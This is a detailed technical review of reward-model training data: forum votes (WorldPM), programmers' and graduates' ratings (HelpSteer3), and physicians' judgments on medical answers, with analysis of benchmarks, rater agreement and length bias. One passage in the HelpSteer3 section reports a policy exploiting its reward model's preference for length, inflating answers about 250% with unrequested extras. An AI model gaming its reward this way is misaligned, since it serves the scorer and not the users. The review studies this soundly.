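The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent. "Human preference" means agreement with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. "Checkable answers" is the average accuracy on five tests in which one answer is right and the other wrong, covering programming, mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following.

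Reward models trained on Stack Exchange beat those trained on the other two forums on all of these and on two further benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. Within Stack Exchange, the subject made almost no difference. A model trained on votes from the more than 170 boards other than mathematics and Stack Overflow, on topics from physics to freelancing, judged checkable answers about as well as one trained on programming votes. Oversampling the rarer programming topics also changed little.

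The mathematics board's lead on RM-Bench is probably too small to mean much. Each average has a standard error of a little over 1 point. The average also includes chat and safety, so it can't show that mathematics votes helped with mathematics in particular. (Wang and colleagues left out RM-Bench's style variants, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones in this report.)

They conclude that preferences carry over from one subject to another. This is plausible for general preferences, but accuracy on checkable answers is only 62–63%. Results may be so similar across boards because voters on all of them favor the same broad qualities, such as care and completeness. If so, the model's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones might come mostly from pretraining.

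The size of the vote margin hardly mattered. A reward model trained on pairs that differed by one or two votes scored 59.4% on checkable answers and 75.2% on RM-Bench, while one trained on pairs that differed by at least eleven votes scored 60.5% and 71.1%. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner therefore discards a lot of data for little or no gain.

### Fifteen million pairs

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. They trained the models to score the answer with more votes above the other. They describe this as the binary method from 2021, but Askell and colleagues call it ranked training, so WorldPM does not test good/bad labels. It also uses only the comparison loss, which had transferred poorly in the earlier study. The larger models transferred anyway, possibly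 because they were stronger to begin with or were trained on more pairs.

As training went on, Wang and colleagues measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets of three kinds:

| Test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws planted in good-looking answers | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Telling correct answers from incorrect ones | No improvement | Improves weakly on some sets, worsens on others | Improves on all six sets |
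| Agreeing with human or AI preferences | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

The planted flaws include factual errors and well-written answers that miss the question. Here the loss followed a power law for every model, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by roughly the same proportion.

Correctness was harder to judge. When trained on more votes, the 7B model got slightly better at judging simple Python programs and at telling whether an answer followed instructions. It got worse on RM-Bench's programming tasks and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every policy in the Stack Overflow studies had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so more votes alone might not have helped those projects much.

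Wang and colleagues also report that the training loss in the 72B run dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. They call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. However, this was a single event in one run, and a change in the kind of training pairs at that point could cause a similar drop.

### Why agreement with raters did not improve

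The preference labels came from Chatbot Arena users, GPT-4, and the raters behind HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same NVIDIA series as HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 labels "expert annotations", but elsewhere in the paper they more accurately call the raters "trained". The raters followed guidelines and had their labels checked for consensus, but they weren't chosen as specialists in the subjects they judged. The flat result is therefore no evidence about how programmers or scientists would vote.

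A model's loss can stay flat or rise even if it ranks no more pairs wrongly. Suppose a model agrees with the raters on 65% of pairs. If its two scores always differ by 0.62, its average loss is 0.65. If they always differ by 3, the loss is 1.10, although the model ranks every pair the same way. Longer training can make a model more confident by widening the difference between its scores, and when labels are this noisy, large differences raise the loss.

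The explanation that Wang and colleagues prefer is style. To test it, they fitted a formula that predicts each label from the reward model's scores and the visible style of the answers:

$$R = \alpha\,\big[r(x,y_0) - r(x,y_1)\big] + \beta^{\top} Z$$

Here $Z$ is the difference between the two answers in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to best predict the raters' choices when $R$ replaces the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters prefer long answers and the reward model doesn't score them higher, $\beta$ corrects for this, and the result is a fairer measure of how well the model judges content. Fitting $\alpha$ also corrects for the model's overconfidence.

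Controlling for style substantially changed the loss on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels. The 72B model then generally did better than the 7B model, though it stayed slightly behind on the GPT-4 labels, so style had been obscuring some of the benefit of size. Style does not explain why more data failed to help, because the losses still stayed flat as data increased, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open. The HelpSteer2 results are even harder for their account to explain, because controlling for style barely changed them and more data did not improve them either.

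The analysis is more convincing about how the reward models change. Early in training, they got 82% of held-out Stack Exchange pairs right when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant on the first group and rose slowly on the second. At first, length predicted the models' choices much better than it predicted the votes, and this gap shrank with more data and larger models. Singhal and colleagues had removed a similar bias by balancing their pairs by length. Training on fifteen million pairs seems to reduce the bias without balancing, but not eliminate it.

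*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found the same excess in other reward models and in language models used as judges. These models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1%. Across all the biases studied, their choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

When a reward model starts to prefer shorter answers, whether it appears to improve can depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each prompt and used WorldPM to pick the best. As WorldPM's training continued, it picked shorter answers. Scores on Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, rose until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which asks only for the best answer "from a human perspective", the 72B WorldPM model did best after 0.6 million.

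Some of the disagreement comes from rater error. One Chatbot Arena prompt asks whether $a+c$ always divides $b+d$ when $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. It does not, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user preferred an answer with a bogus proof that it does. WorldPM scored the bogus proof −1.84 and the answer with the counterexample 0.76, which amounts to a 93% preference for the correct answer. In another case, the user chose a short browser script that cannot work over a longer one that does. Wang and colleagues picked these examples to make their point and don't estimate how common such mistakes are. Still, the examples show that higher agreement with general raters is not always an improvement on technical prompts.

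### Fine-tuning after the votes

WorldPM is meant mainly as a starting point for further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the forum stage on three preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and RLHFlow (800,000). The table gives the 72B model's style-controlled accuracies, first without the forum stage and then with it.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
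|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench code | 60.75 → 69.30 | 67.32 → 70.18 | 72.15 → 73.46 |
| Simple Python programs (MBPP-Plus) | 70.50 → 78.76 | 75.02 → 79.46 | 82.28 → 82.39 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 72.78 → 77.69 | 73.72 → 77.79 | 87.81 → 86.20 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 57.66 → 59.63 | 59.22 → 61.19 | 62.52 → 63.75 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 64.76 → 66.68 | 65.12 → 66.94 | 68.14 → 68.93 |
| Planted factual errors (RM-Bench chat) | 81.01 → 82.17 | 80.23 → 79.46 | 85.66 → 84.50 |

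The forum stage, with 7,000 pairs, added more than 8 points on both programming tests. The paper reports the RM-Bench gain as 14.08%, which is relative to the starting score. RM-Bench's code section is small, so its accuracies before and after the forum stage each have a standard error of about 3 points, but the gain is unlikely to be due to chance because the other programming test showed a similar one.

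The gains shrink as the fine-tuning data grows. With 800,000 pairs, they nearly disappear on simple Python programs and become a small loss in mathematics. Size may not be the only cause, because the three datasets also differ in quality and content. The gains lasted longer for the 7B model, where the forum stage still added 2.4 points on RM-Bench's code part and 3.9 in mathematics with 800,000 pairs. The 72B model scored higher on RM-Bench code with 800,000 ordinary preference pairs and no forum votes (72.15%) than with 15 million votes and 7,000 pairs (69.30%).

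Fine-tuning could also undo what the model had learned from forum votes. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM found about 90% of the planted factual errors, more than any of the fine-tuned models in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features. Another possibility is that training on the new labels, which came largely from general tasks, made the model penalize such errors less.

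Reinforcement learning is the more important test of a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained two 72B reward models on in-house preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, which had already been trained on forum data. They then used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Using the reward model that started from WorldPM instead of the other raised QwQ-32B's score from 56.63 to 64.51 on in-house code tests and from 60.06 to 62.37 on mathematics. These benchmarks follow the method of Arena Hard, so the scores reflect an AI judge's opinion of the answers.

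Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, where they used the UltraFeedback version of WorldPM to train four policies. Before and after training, they tested each policy on 20 public benchmarks, including programming benchmarks that run the generated code.

| Policy | Coding | Knowledge | Average of all benchmarks |
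|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 74.40 → 77.13 | 60.94 → 61.08 | 56.49 → 60.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.69 → 70.86 | 49.39 → 49.70 | 47.36 → 49.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.24 → 77.48 | 61.98 → 59.48 | 54.95 → 58.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.56 → 86.79 | 71.07 → 69.05 | 64.49 → 67.15 |

Every average score rose, mostly because the policies gained between 6 and 11 points on general tasks. Coding improved clearly for only one policy, and both Qwen models lost about 2 points on knowledge. Other conventional reward models often lowered scores more, and one cut the Llama model's coding score to 58.57. Dou and colleagues also tested reward models on choosing between the second- and third-best answers to science and engineering questions. No conventional reward model, including WorldPM, got more than 54.8% right.

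Dou and colleagues were promoting a rival reward model that compares each answer with a reference answer, although three of them had also worked on WorldPM. Their experiment did not include a version of WorldPM trained without the forum votes, so it does not isolate the effect of the votes. It does show that a reward model that scores well on technical pairs may still add little to a policy's technical ability.

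### Votes or the base model

The fine-tuning comparison isolates the forum stage fairly well, because both models start from the same Qwen2.5 base model. But the forum stage supplies millions of technical answers as well as the votes on them, and it may also just bring out knowledge that the base model already has. Only the 72B model improved on every test of correctness, and the choice of board made very little difference. Both results suggest that the base model is the main source of knowledge.

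Wang and colleagues tried to clean the data by scoring Stack Exchange pairs with an existing reward model, Qwen2.5-72B-RM, and training separate 7B models on pairs where its scores matched the votes and pairs where they did not. The model trained on the pairs where the scores most strongly contradicted the votes got only 35.0% of checkable answers right and 24.6% of RM-Bench. Reversing all its choices would raise these figures to 65.0% and 75.4%, almost the same as for models trained on pairs where the scores and votes matched. This suggests that it had learned to separate good answers from bad ones about as well as those models, but scored the bad ones higher.

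The base model may already have been able to distinguish better answers from worse, with the labels mainly indicating which to reward. The experiment doesn't prove this, because sorting the pairs with a reward model may also have passed on what that model had learned.

Wang and colleagues treat the disputed votes as genuine human preferences and argue against removing them, because filtering would only train the new model to copy the old one. That concern is reasonable, but for technical use, votes that train a model to prefer wrong answers look more like errors than legitimate differences in taste. Removing the disputed votes raised the Stack Exchange model's score on checkable answers only slightly, from 62.1% to 64.1%, but raised the Quora model's score much more, from 57.7% to 62.9%.

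Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, relied heavily on curation instead. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million, using human checks, AI labels and reward models similar to the filter that Wang and colleagues rejected. Their 8B reward model beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. Because the pairs came from more than 40 sources, the result supports curation in general but provides little evidence about forum votes specifically.

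*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the base model matters even when the labels are identical. The researchers trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference pairs with the same settings, then used them to score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The two became close only after training on roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. These differences concern values, and the base model's effect might be different for knowledge of code. WorldPM has far more pairs but uses only Qwen2.5 models, so it offers no comparison between base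 models.

The WorldPM paper doesn't report two runs that would better separate the possible sources of the model's knowledge. One would train the model on the same 15 million pairs with the votes shuffled at random. The other would train it only to predict the text of the winning answers, as Askell and colleagues did in a 2021 control.

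## Preferences from programmers and science graduates

Forum votes come from whoever happens to visit, and a vote count doesn't show whether anyone checked the answer. Developers who want more control can pay people with relevant training to compare answers. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (not the WorldPM team) did this for HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025. They trained separate reward models on each group's ratings, which gives some idea of what the specialists added.

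### Who rated what

The dataset has 40,476 comparisons in four parts:

| Part | Comparisons | Requirement for raters | Weighted kappa | Extra length of preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No subject requirement | 0.896 | 8.7% |
| STEM | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 | 10.6% |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering work | 0.897 | 19.4% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 | 3.6% |

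The prompts are real requests to ChatGPT from two public collections. The code prompts come from the older collection, which ends in April 2023. For each prompt, NVIDIA used answers from two different models in a pool of 17, so a reward model can gain accuracy by recognising the stronger model's style.

Three to five people independently rated each pair of answers on a six-point scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained their ratings in a sentence or two. They could also mark both answers as too bad to compare. NVIDIA encouraged web searches and banned AI tools, but its published guidelines contain no instruction to run the code.

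Raters were instructed to put correctness ahead of clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if two answers seemed tied. Code raters also had to check whether the code had enough comments to be readable and followed an established coding style. The raters' written reasons partly reflect these priorities. Words about correctness appear in 62% of the STEM raters' reasons, 55% of the programmers' and 49% of the general raters'. Programmers mentioned length or detail more often than the other groups did, in 38% of their reasons.

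NVIDIA told all raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and told those outside the code group to also skip tasks that involved writing or understanding non-trivial code. This was sensible quality control, but it means no general rater labelled the code pairs.

### What a kappa of 0.9 means

Raw agreement can be misleading. If two raters each choose the first answer nine times in ten without reading anything, they will still agree on 82% of pairs. Kappa corrects for agreement of this kind. The quadratic-weighted version also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

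$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one rater gives score $i$ and another gives score $j$ to the same pair of answers, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen if the scores were shuffled across pairs. A disagreement between +1 and +3 counts four times as much as one between +1 and +2. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.897 for code means the average squared gap between raters' scores was about a tenth of what shuffling would give.

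However, NVIDIA calculated these kappas after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair, it kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and it dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. The final label was the average of the three ratings, rounded to a whole number. NVIDIA excluded pairs that rounded to 0 from reward model training.

The HelpSteer3 paper gives no kappa for the raw ratings, but *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports one of 0.489 for an earlier dataset that went through the same procedure. Keeping the three closest ratings and dropping the 10% of pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing ties raised it to 0.878. For example, a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3 is dropped because its three closest ratings, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Agreement also depended on heavy selection in the parent dataset,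 *HelpSteer2* (2024), where quality control raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 and about half of all annotations were eventually thrown out.

A filter like this can produce a high kappa from ratings that contain no information. If three raters chose among the six points at random, 60 of the 216 possible sets of ratings would span two points or fewer and pass the filter. Kappa among those 60 would be about 0.83, with distance measured in points on the scale. NVIDIA's raters were not guessing, but the nearly identical kappas of 0.894 to 0.897 can't be used to tell whether programmers agreed with one another more than general raters did.

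With five ratings, the rule about spread never removes anything, because at least three must favour the same answer, and ratings that favour the same answer are at most two points apart. Suppose two programmers rate the first answer much better because the second leaks memory, and three rate the second slightly better. The scores are −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1. The filter keeps the three 1s, and the pair enters the dataset as perfect agreement that the leaking code is slightly better.

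Every label used for training is also unanimous by construction. Three ratings within two points of each other can fall on opposite sides of zero only if they include both −1 and +1, and any such set averages out to a tie. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compared HelpSteer3's labels with the ratings behind them and, as expected, found 100% agreement at every strength of preference. Testing the labels' reliability would require ratings that were not used to form them.

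### Training on one group's ratings at a time

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the dataset, always starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested the models on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted pairs whose labels did not depend on human opinion, because people judging hard questions may choose the more plausible or the longer answer. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, checked each attempt automatically, and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. This gave 350 pairs, 42 of them for programming-contest problems. As in RM-Bench, both answers in a pair come from the same model, and the labels depend only on correctness.

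| Training data | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding | RM-Bench easy pairs | RM-Bench hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.5 | 54.8 | 94.0 | 52.2 |
| STEM only | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| General only | 63.1 | 59.5 | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| Multilingual only | 66.8 | 59.5 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| General, STEM and code | 69.3 | 66.7 | 92.1 | 71.1 |
| General, STEM and multilingual | 68.4 | 71.4 | 88.0 | 69.3 |
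| All four | 66.1 | 71.4 | 89.4 | 71.9 |

The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly. The easy and hard columns cover all of RM-Bench's subjects.

The reward model trained on programmers' ratings of code had nearly twice as much data as the one trained on science graduates' ratings, but it was worse at judging code. The science graduates had skipped coding tasks, so their ratings covered almost no code. The model trained on multilingual ratings also scored slightly higher than the one trained on code ratings on the code part of RM-Bench. Removing the code ratings from the full mix raised the RM-Bench code score by 2.3 points and did not change the JudgeBench coding score.

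These differences may be due to chance. On JudgeBench, 54.8% is 23 of 42 pairs and 66.7% is 28, a gap of five pairs, and each percentage has a standard error of more than 7 points. Even if the two models disagreed on only those five pairs, chance would produce a result this lopsided about 6% of the time, and any further disagreements would weaken the evidence. RM-Bench's code part is also small, so its 3-point gap could be chance too. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), which draws on 1,055 contest problems, would be a much better benchmark for repeating the comparison.

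On RM-Bench code, the code-only model beat the general-only model by 2.4 points. It also beat models that NVIDIA trained on three earlier preference datasets, which scored between 60.6% and 63.7%. These results are consistent with programmers' ratings being somewhat useful for judging correctness, but they give no sign that such ratings are more useful for this than ratings of science answers.

How the reward model reaches its score mattered more than which ratings it learned from. Wang and colleagues built their critique-writing reward models on a model already trained to reason. One, trained on the general, STEM and code ratings, got 36 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs right. Another got 34 after training on HelpSteer2-Preference, whose prompts exclude code and whose raters were not chosen as specialists. Both easily beat every conventional reward model in the table. When the team applied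 the same method to ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using all four parts of the dataset, the resulting model got only 19 right. As with the forum votes, much of the ability to judge code seems to come from the model developers start with.

### Readability, length or missed errors

Wang and colleagues suggest that the code-only model did poorly because its raters' criteria differed from those of the benchmarks. The raters rewarded comments and good style as well as correct code, as NVIDIA had asked them to, but RM-Bench's code solutions often have few comments. If this explanation is right, the code ratings contain useful information that tests of correctness alone don't capture.

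The results on easy and hard pairs partly support this. In easy pairs style favours the better answer, and in hard pairs it favours the worse one. The code-only model had the highest easy score and by far the lowest hard score. The gap between them was 42 points, compared with 21 for the STEM-only model. When the two answers had the same style, the code-only model scored 82.1%, only 3.6 points below the model trained on general, STEM and code ratings together. It had evidently learned a strong preference about style, which explains most of its deficit.

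But most of RM-Bench's prompts have nothing to do with code, and a preference for well-commented functions alone would not lead a model to choose a long, false answer about history. The programmers' preferred answers were 19.4% longer than the rejected ones, the largest difference of any group. The multilingual raters' preferred answers were only 3.6% longer, and the model trained on their ratings did best on hard pairs. The code-only model seems to have learned partly to favor longer answers. Comments make answers longer, so it is hard to separate a preference for readable code from a preference for length in this data.

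If raters followed NVIDIA's ranking rules and put correctness first, comments should have decided only the pairs in which both programs seemed about equally correct. Most pairs may have been like that, or raters may have missed bugs and judged what they could see. The dataset has no unit tests for checking which is true.

The training loss may have added to the effect of style. It multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry loss by the strength of the preference, $m$:

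$$L = -m\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A pair rated "much better" has $m = 3$, so it counts three times as much as one rated "slightly better". Wang and colleagues had found that this weighting raised accuracy on an older benchmark from 91.5% to 92.7%. However, NVIDIA's guidelines reserve "much better" for major mistakes and for major differences in readability and formatting. A badly formatted program could therefore affect training as much as a wrong one.

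It also matters whose idea of readability the model learns. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*. They had 73 people with a software engineering background and a computer science degree compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem in different ways, so one might have many comments and the other few. Three people rated each pair on a six-point scale, and the researchers did not filter the ratings for agreement.

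Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, with a gap of 1.49 for readability and 1.93 for commenting. Random ratings would differ by 1.94 on average, so these experts had almost no shared view on how heavily to comment code. Many had strong but opposing preferences. The pairs isolate matters of taste, so agreement should be higher when one program is plainly better. Still, the result suggests that a reward for "sufficient" comments reflects NVIDIA's instructions at least as much as any consensus among programmers.

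### From reward model to policy

HelpSteer3's combined general, STEM and code ratings appeared to help with code in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separately with three reward models. One had learned from these combined ratings, another from HelpSteer3's multilingual ratings, and a baseline from HelpSteer2-Preference. They tested the resulting policies on WildBench, in which an AI judge scores responses to 1,024 real user requests.

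| Policy | WildBench coding | WildBench overall | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.7 | 52.5 | 3,790 |
| General, STEM and code reward model | 62.0 | 60.0 | 13,133 |
| Multilingual reward model | 54.7 | 55.5 | 3,607 |
| Baseline reward model | 57.6 | 58.9 | 4,154 |

The combined reward model beat the baseline by 4.4 points in WildBench's coding category. In the other four categories, it ranged from 1.4 points better than the baseline to 0.9 points worse. One would expect the advantage to be concentrated in coding if the programmers' ratings had helped.

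The training prompts are another possible cause, though. Each policy was trained on the same prompts as its reward model, so the combined run included thousands of coding requests, while the baseline run had none because HelpSteer2-Preference leaves them out. Training on coding prompts might have helped even with the baseline reward model. The paper does not report the obvious control, a run with general and STEM ratings but no code ratings.

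The policy trained with the combined reward model also wrote answers about three and a half times as long as before, with sixteen times as many headings. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based musical notation, it added a guide to the notation, an explanation of its choices, a list of software and tips for composing. An AI judge may reward such extras whether or not users want them. In the multilingual run, which used no ratings of code, the coding score rose by 3.0 points while answers became slightly shorter. This gives a rough idea of how much training can improve coding scores without such ratings or longer answers.

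Raters in the three English parts preferred answers that were 9% to 19% longer, and reinforcement learning then made the policy's answers about 250% longer. This is a clear case of a policy exploiting a reward model's preference. The drift penalty was weak, with $\beta$ at 0.01. Wang and colleagues suggest that the general raters may have included many beginners who welcomed extra explanation. That may explain part of the preference for longer answers, but the preference was strongest among the programmers.

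### Specialists and other raters on the same items

No experiment in HelpSteer3 compares programmers with general raters on the same code. The code, STEM and general ratings differ in their prompts, answers and instructions as well as in who gave them. To isolate the effect of expertise, NVIDIA would have had to ask general raters to label the 8,857 code pairs under the programmers' guidelines, then train one reward model on each set of labels. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to make this kind of comparison, although a few come close.

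*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences on code through a website where people ask for a program, see two models' versions running side by side, and vote for the better one. Users can click through the programs and edit the code before voting. Two experts later relabelled 470 of these sessions. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time and with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, which also averages 83.2%.

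This does not show that general raters can replace programmers. The voters had chosen to visit a site for testing code, and they included 15 volunteers recruited for their programming expertise. Many of the requests were for websites, games and diagrams, where anyone can see whether the result works. Zhuo and colleagues argue that people often misjudge code they have only read, and running the programs probably reduced the advantage of expertise. Running a program would do less to reveal a security hole or a function that fails on rare inputs.

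*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) separates the effects of expertise and care, but its task was classifying texts. Subject experts, attentive non-experts and crowd workers labelled the same 20 texts. On the ten texts where language models agreed most, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, and the attentive non-experts did about as well. On the ten where the models agreed least, expert agreement fell to 60%, and the non-experts' agreement fell similarly. Crowd workers had relatively low agreement on both sets. With so few texts the percentages are rough, but attention seems to have mattered more than specialist knowledge. If the same held for code, some of the benefit of hiring programmers would come from getting more careful raters.

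Instructions can also affect how often experts agree. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects at $250 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark of questions about images. In early trials, all three experts agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct. This rose to 75% after the researchers told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions.

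The study's main evidence for the value of experts concerns reasoning. Experts checked worked solutions with correct final answers, in mathematics and in college subjects from medicine to business, and found flawed reasoning in about 40% of them. A verifiable reward that checks only the final answer would have given all of these solutions full marks. The study had no general raters, so it does not show how many of the flaws an attentive non-expert would have caught.

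## Feedback from practitioners on medical and other expert answers

A program can test a function by comparing its output with the correct one, but no program can reliably tell whether a reply to someone with chest pain gives good advice. Often the only way to check one doctor's judgment of that reply is to ask another doctor. Disagreement between practitioners therefore limits both what a reward model can learn from them and how precisely anyone can measure its accuracy.

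Some medical work does allow automatic checks. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which AI agents carry out 100 tasks in a simulated patient-record system. Programs check the state of the records afterwards, but grading the agent's reasoning and notes still requires written criteria.

### Experts judging answers to their own questions

In *EXPERTQA* (2023), Malaviya, Lee and colleagues had experts in 32 fields judge answers sentence by sentence, whereas HelpSteer3's science graduates compared whole answers. They recruited the experts online and required formal education and at least three years' work in the field. The experts wrote 2,177 questions that had come up in their jobs or that they were curious about, such as how to stage and treat a particular oesophageal cancer. Of the 524 people who wrote questions, 92% also judged answers to their own, which is probably why the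 paper elsewhere counts 484 participants.

Bing Chat and five GPT-4 setups produced the answers, and some of these setups searched for documents before or after writing. Experts found 87–89% of GPT-4's answers useful when it wrote without searching first, compared with 73–80% for the systems that searched first. When GPT-4 supplied its own citations, it named plausible sites such as nasa.gov, but more than 60% of the time the page's content did not match the claim. Systems that searched first more often gave sources that fully supported what they wrote, so a reward for usefulness alone would have favoured the answers with worse sources.

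Experts called just over half of the sentences definitely correct. In many fields they called more than 85% at least probably correct, so they often thought a sentence was right but weren't certain. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the experts had too little time to be sure. Sources did not fully support about 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims. The experts did not consider the source fully reliable for about 51% of medical claims.

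An automatic fact-checker that used GPT-3.5 and Google search missed most of the errors. Its F1 score for incorrect claims, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of claims it flagged that were wrong, was 0.12. Its F1 score for correct claims was 0.92.

Only one expert judged each answer. Malaviya and colleagues checked the experts' labels on 60 engineering and 60 medical questions, and for most types of label they agreed more than 85% of the time. However, checking existing labels usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

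### Medical preferences from GPT-4, corrected by experts

In *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 did most of the labelling, scoring eight answers to each of about 100,000 medical prompts. After dropping ties, the researchers had about 1.8 million pairs of answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, UltraMedRM, on these pairs and general preference data.

The researchers held back 1,000 pairs for a test set. Three experts, each with at least three years of research experience in biomedicine, checked GPT-4's labels using academic search engines. The researchers kept the 777 pairs on which at least two experts agreed. The experts had overruled GPT-4 on 163 of these (21%).

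| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Length | GPT-4 overruled | Medical average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 90.3 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 75.1 | 67.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 89.5 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 92.9 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 85.3 |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B | 95.8 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 74.9 | 78.5 | 87.1 |
| UltraMedRM-8B | 94.1 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 85.5 |

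The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent, and the last column comes from RewardBench, a general test. UltraMedRM beat the best general reward model by 2.1 points in medicine, but about four-fifths of that lead came from the length-based pairs, where it judged 12 more of the 180 pairs correctly. On hard pairs it did no better than the general models. General scores did not predict medical scores well. PairRM beat UltraRM by 20 points on RewardBench but by only 3 in medicine.

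The reward model UltraMedRM got its medical training labels from GPT-4, but its preferences matched the experts' on 77% of the pairs where they had overruled GPT-4. Many of GPT-4's errors were therefore probably isolated mistakes that average out over a large dataset. If GPT-4 had made the same error consistently, the reward model would have learned it.

Zhang and colleagues also used reward models to choose among several answers to medical exam questions. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the answers, UltraMedRM raised the average score from 68.6% to 71.4%, while a general reward model lowered it to 62.9%. A majority vote among the answers reached 71.5% without any reward model. After the researchers fine-tuned the 8B model on medical questions, the general reward model did nearly as well as UltraMedRM (78.3% against 78.7%).

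The 223 discarded pairs included badly worded questions, questions too difficult to settle, and pairs in which both answers were wrong. Removing them makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real use, because training can include such questions and the reward model will still have to score the policy's answers. UltraMedRM got about 81% of the 777 remaining pairs right. If it did no better than guessing on the others, its accuracy on all 1,000 would be about 74%, though some of the discarded pairs may have no correct label. The two-expert rule also gives a two-to-one vote the same weight as a unanimous one.

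### How often doctors agree

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, collected 7,034 medical preference pairs from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3 and had three physicians relabel each one. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest (kappa 0.47). A two-of-three majority rule would have kept every pair and hidden the disagreement on nearly half of them.

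These figures imply that two physicians chosen at random would agree on about 70% of pairs. Physicians agreed with the original labels, which mostly came from ordinary users, on 60–64%. Expertise evidently changes some labels, but much of the disagreement between physicians and lay users also occurs between physicians. The comparison doesn't show which labels produce better models, because Lyu and colleagues did not train on the users' labels separately.

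OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a much larger source of evidence, with 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria that physicians wrote for judging the replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and nearly all cases had only two graders.

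The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa is only about 0.36. HelpSteer3's kappas were much higher, but only after filtering.

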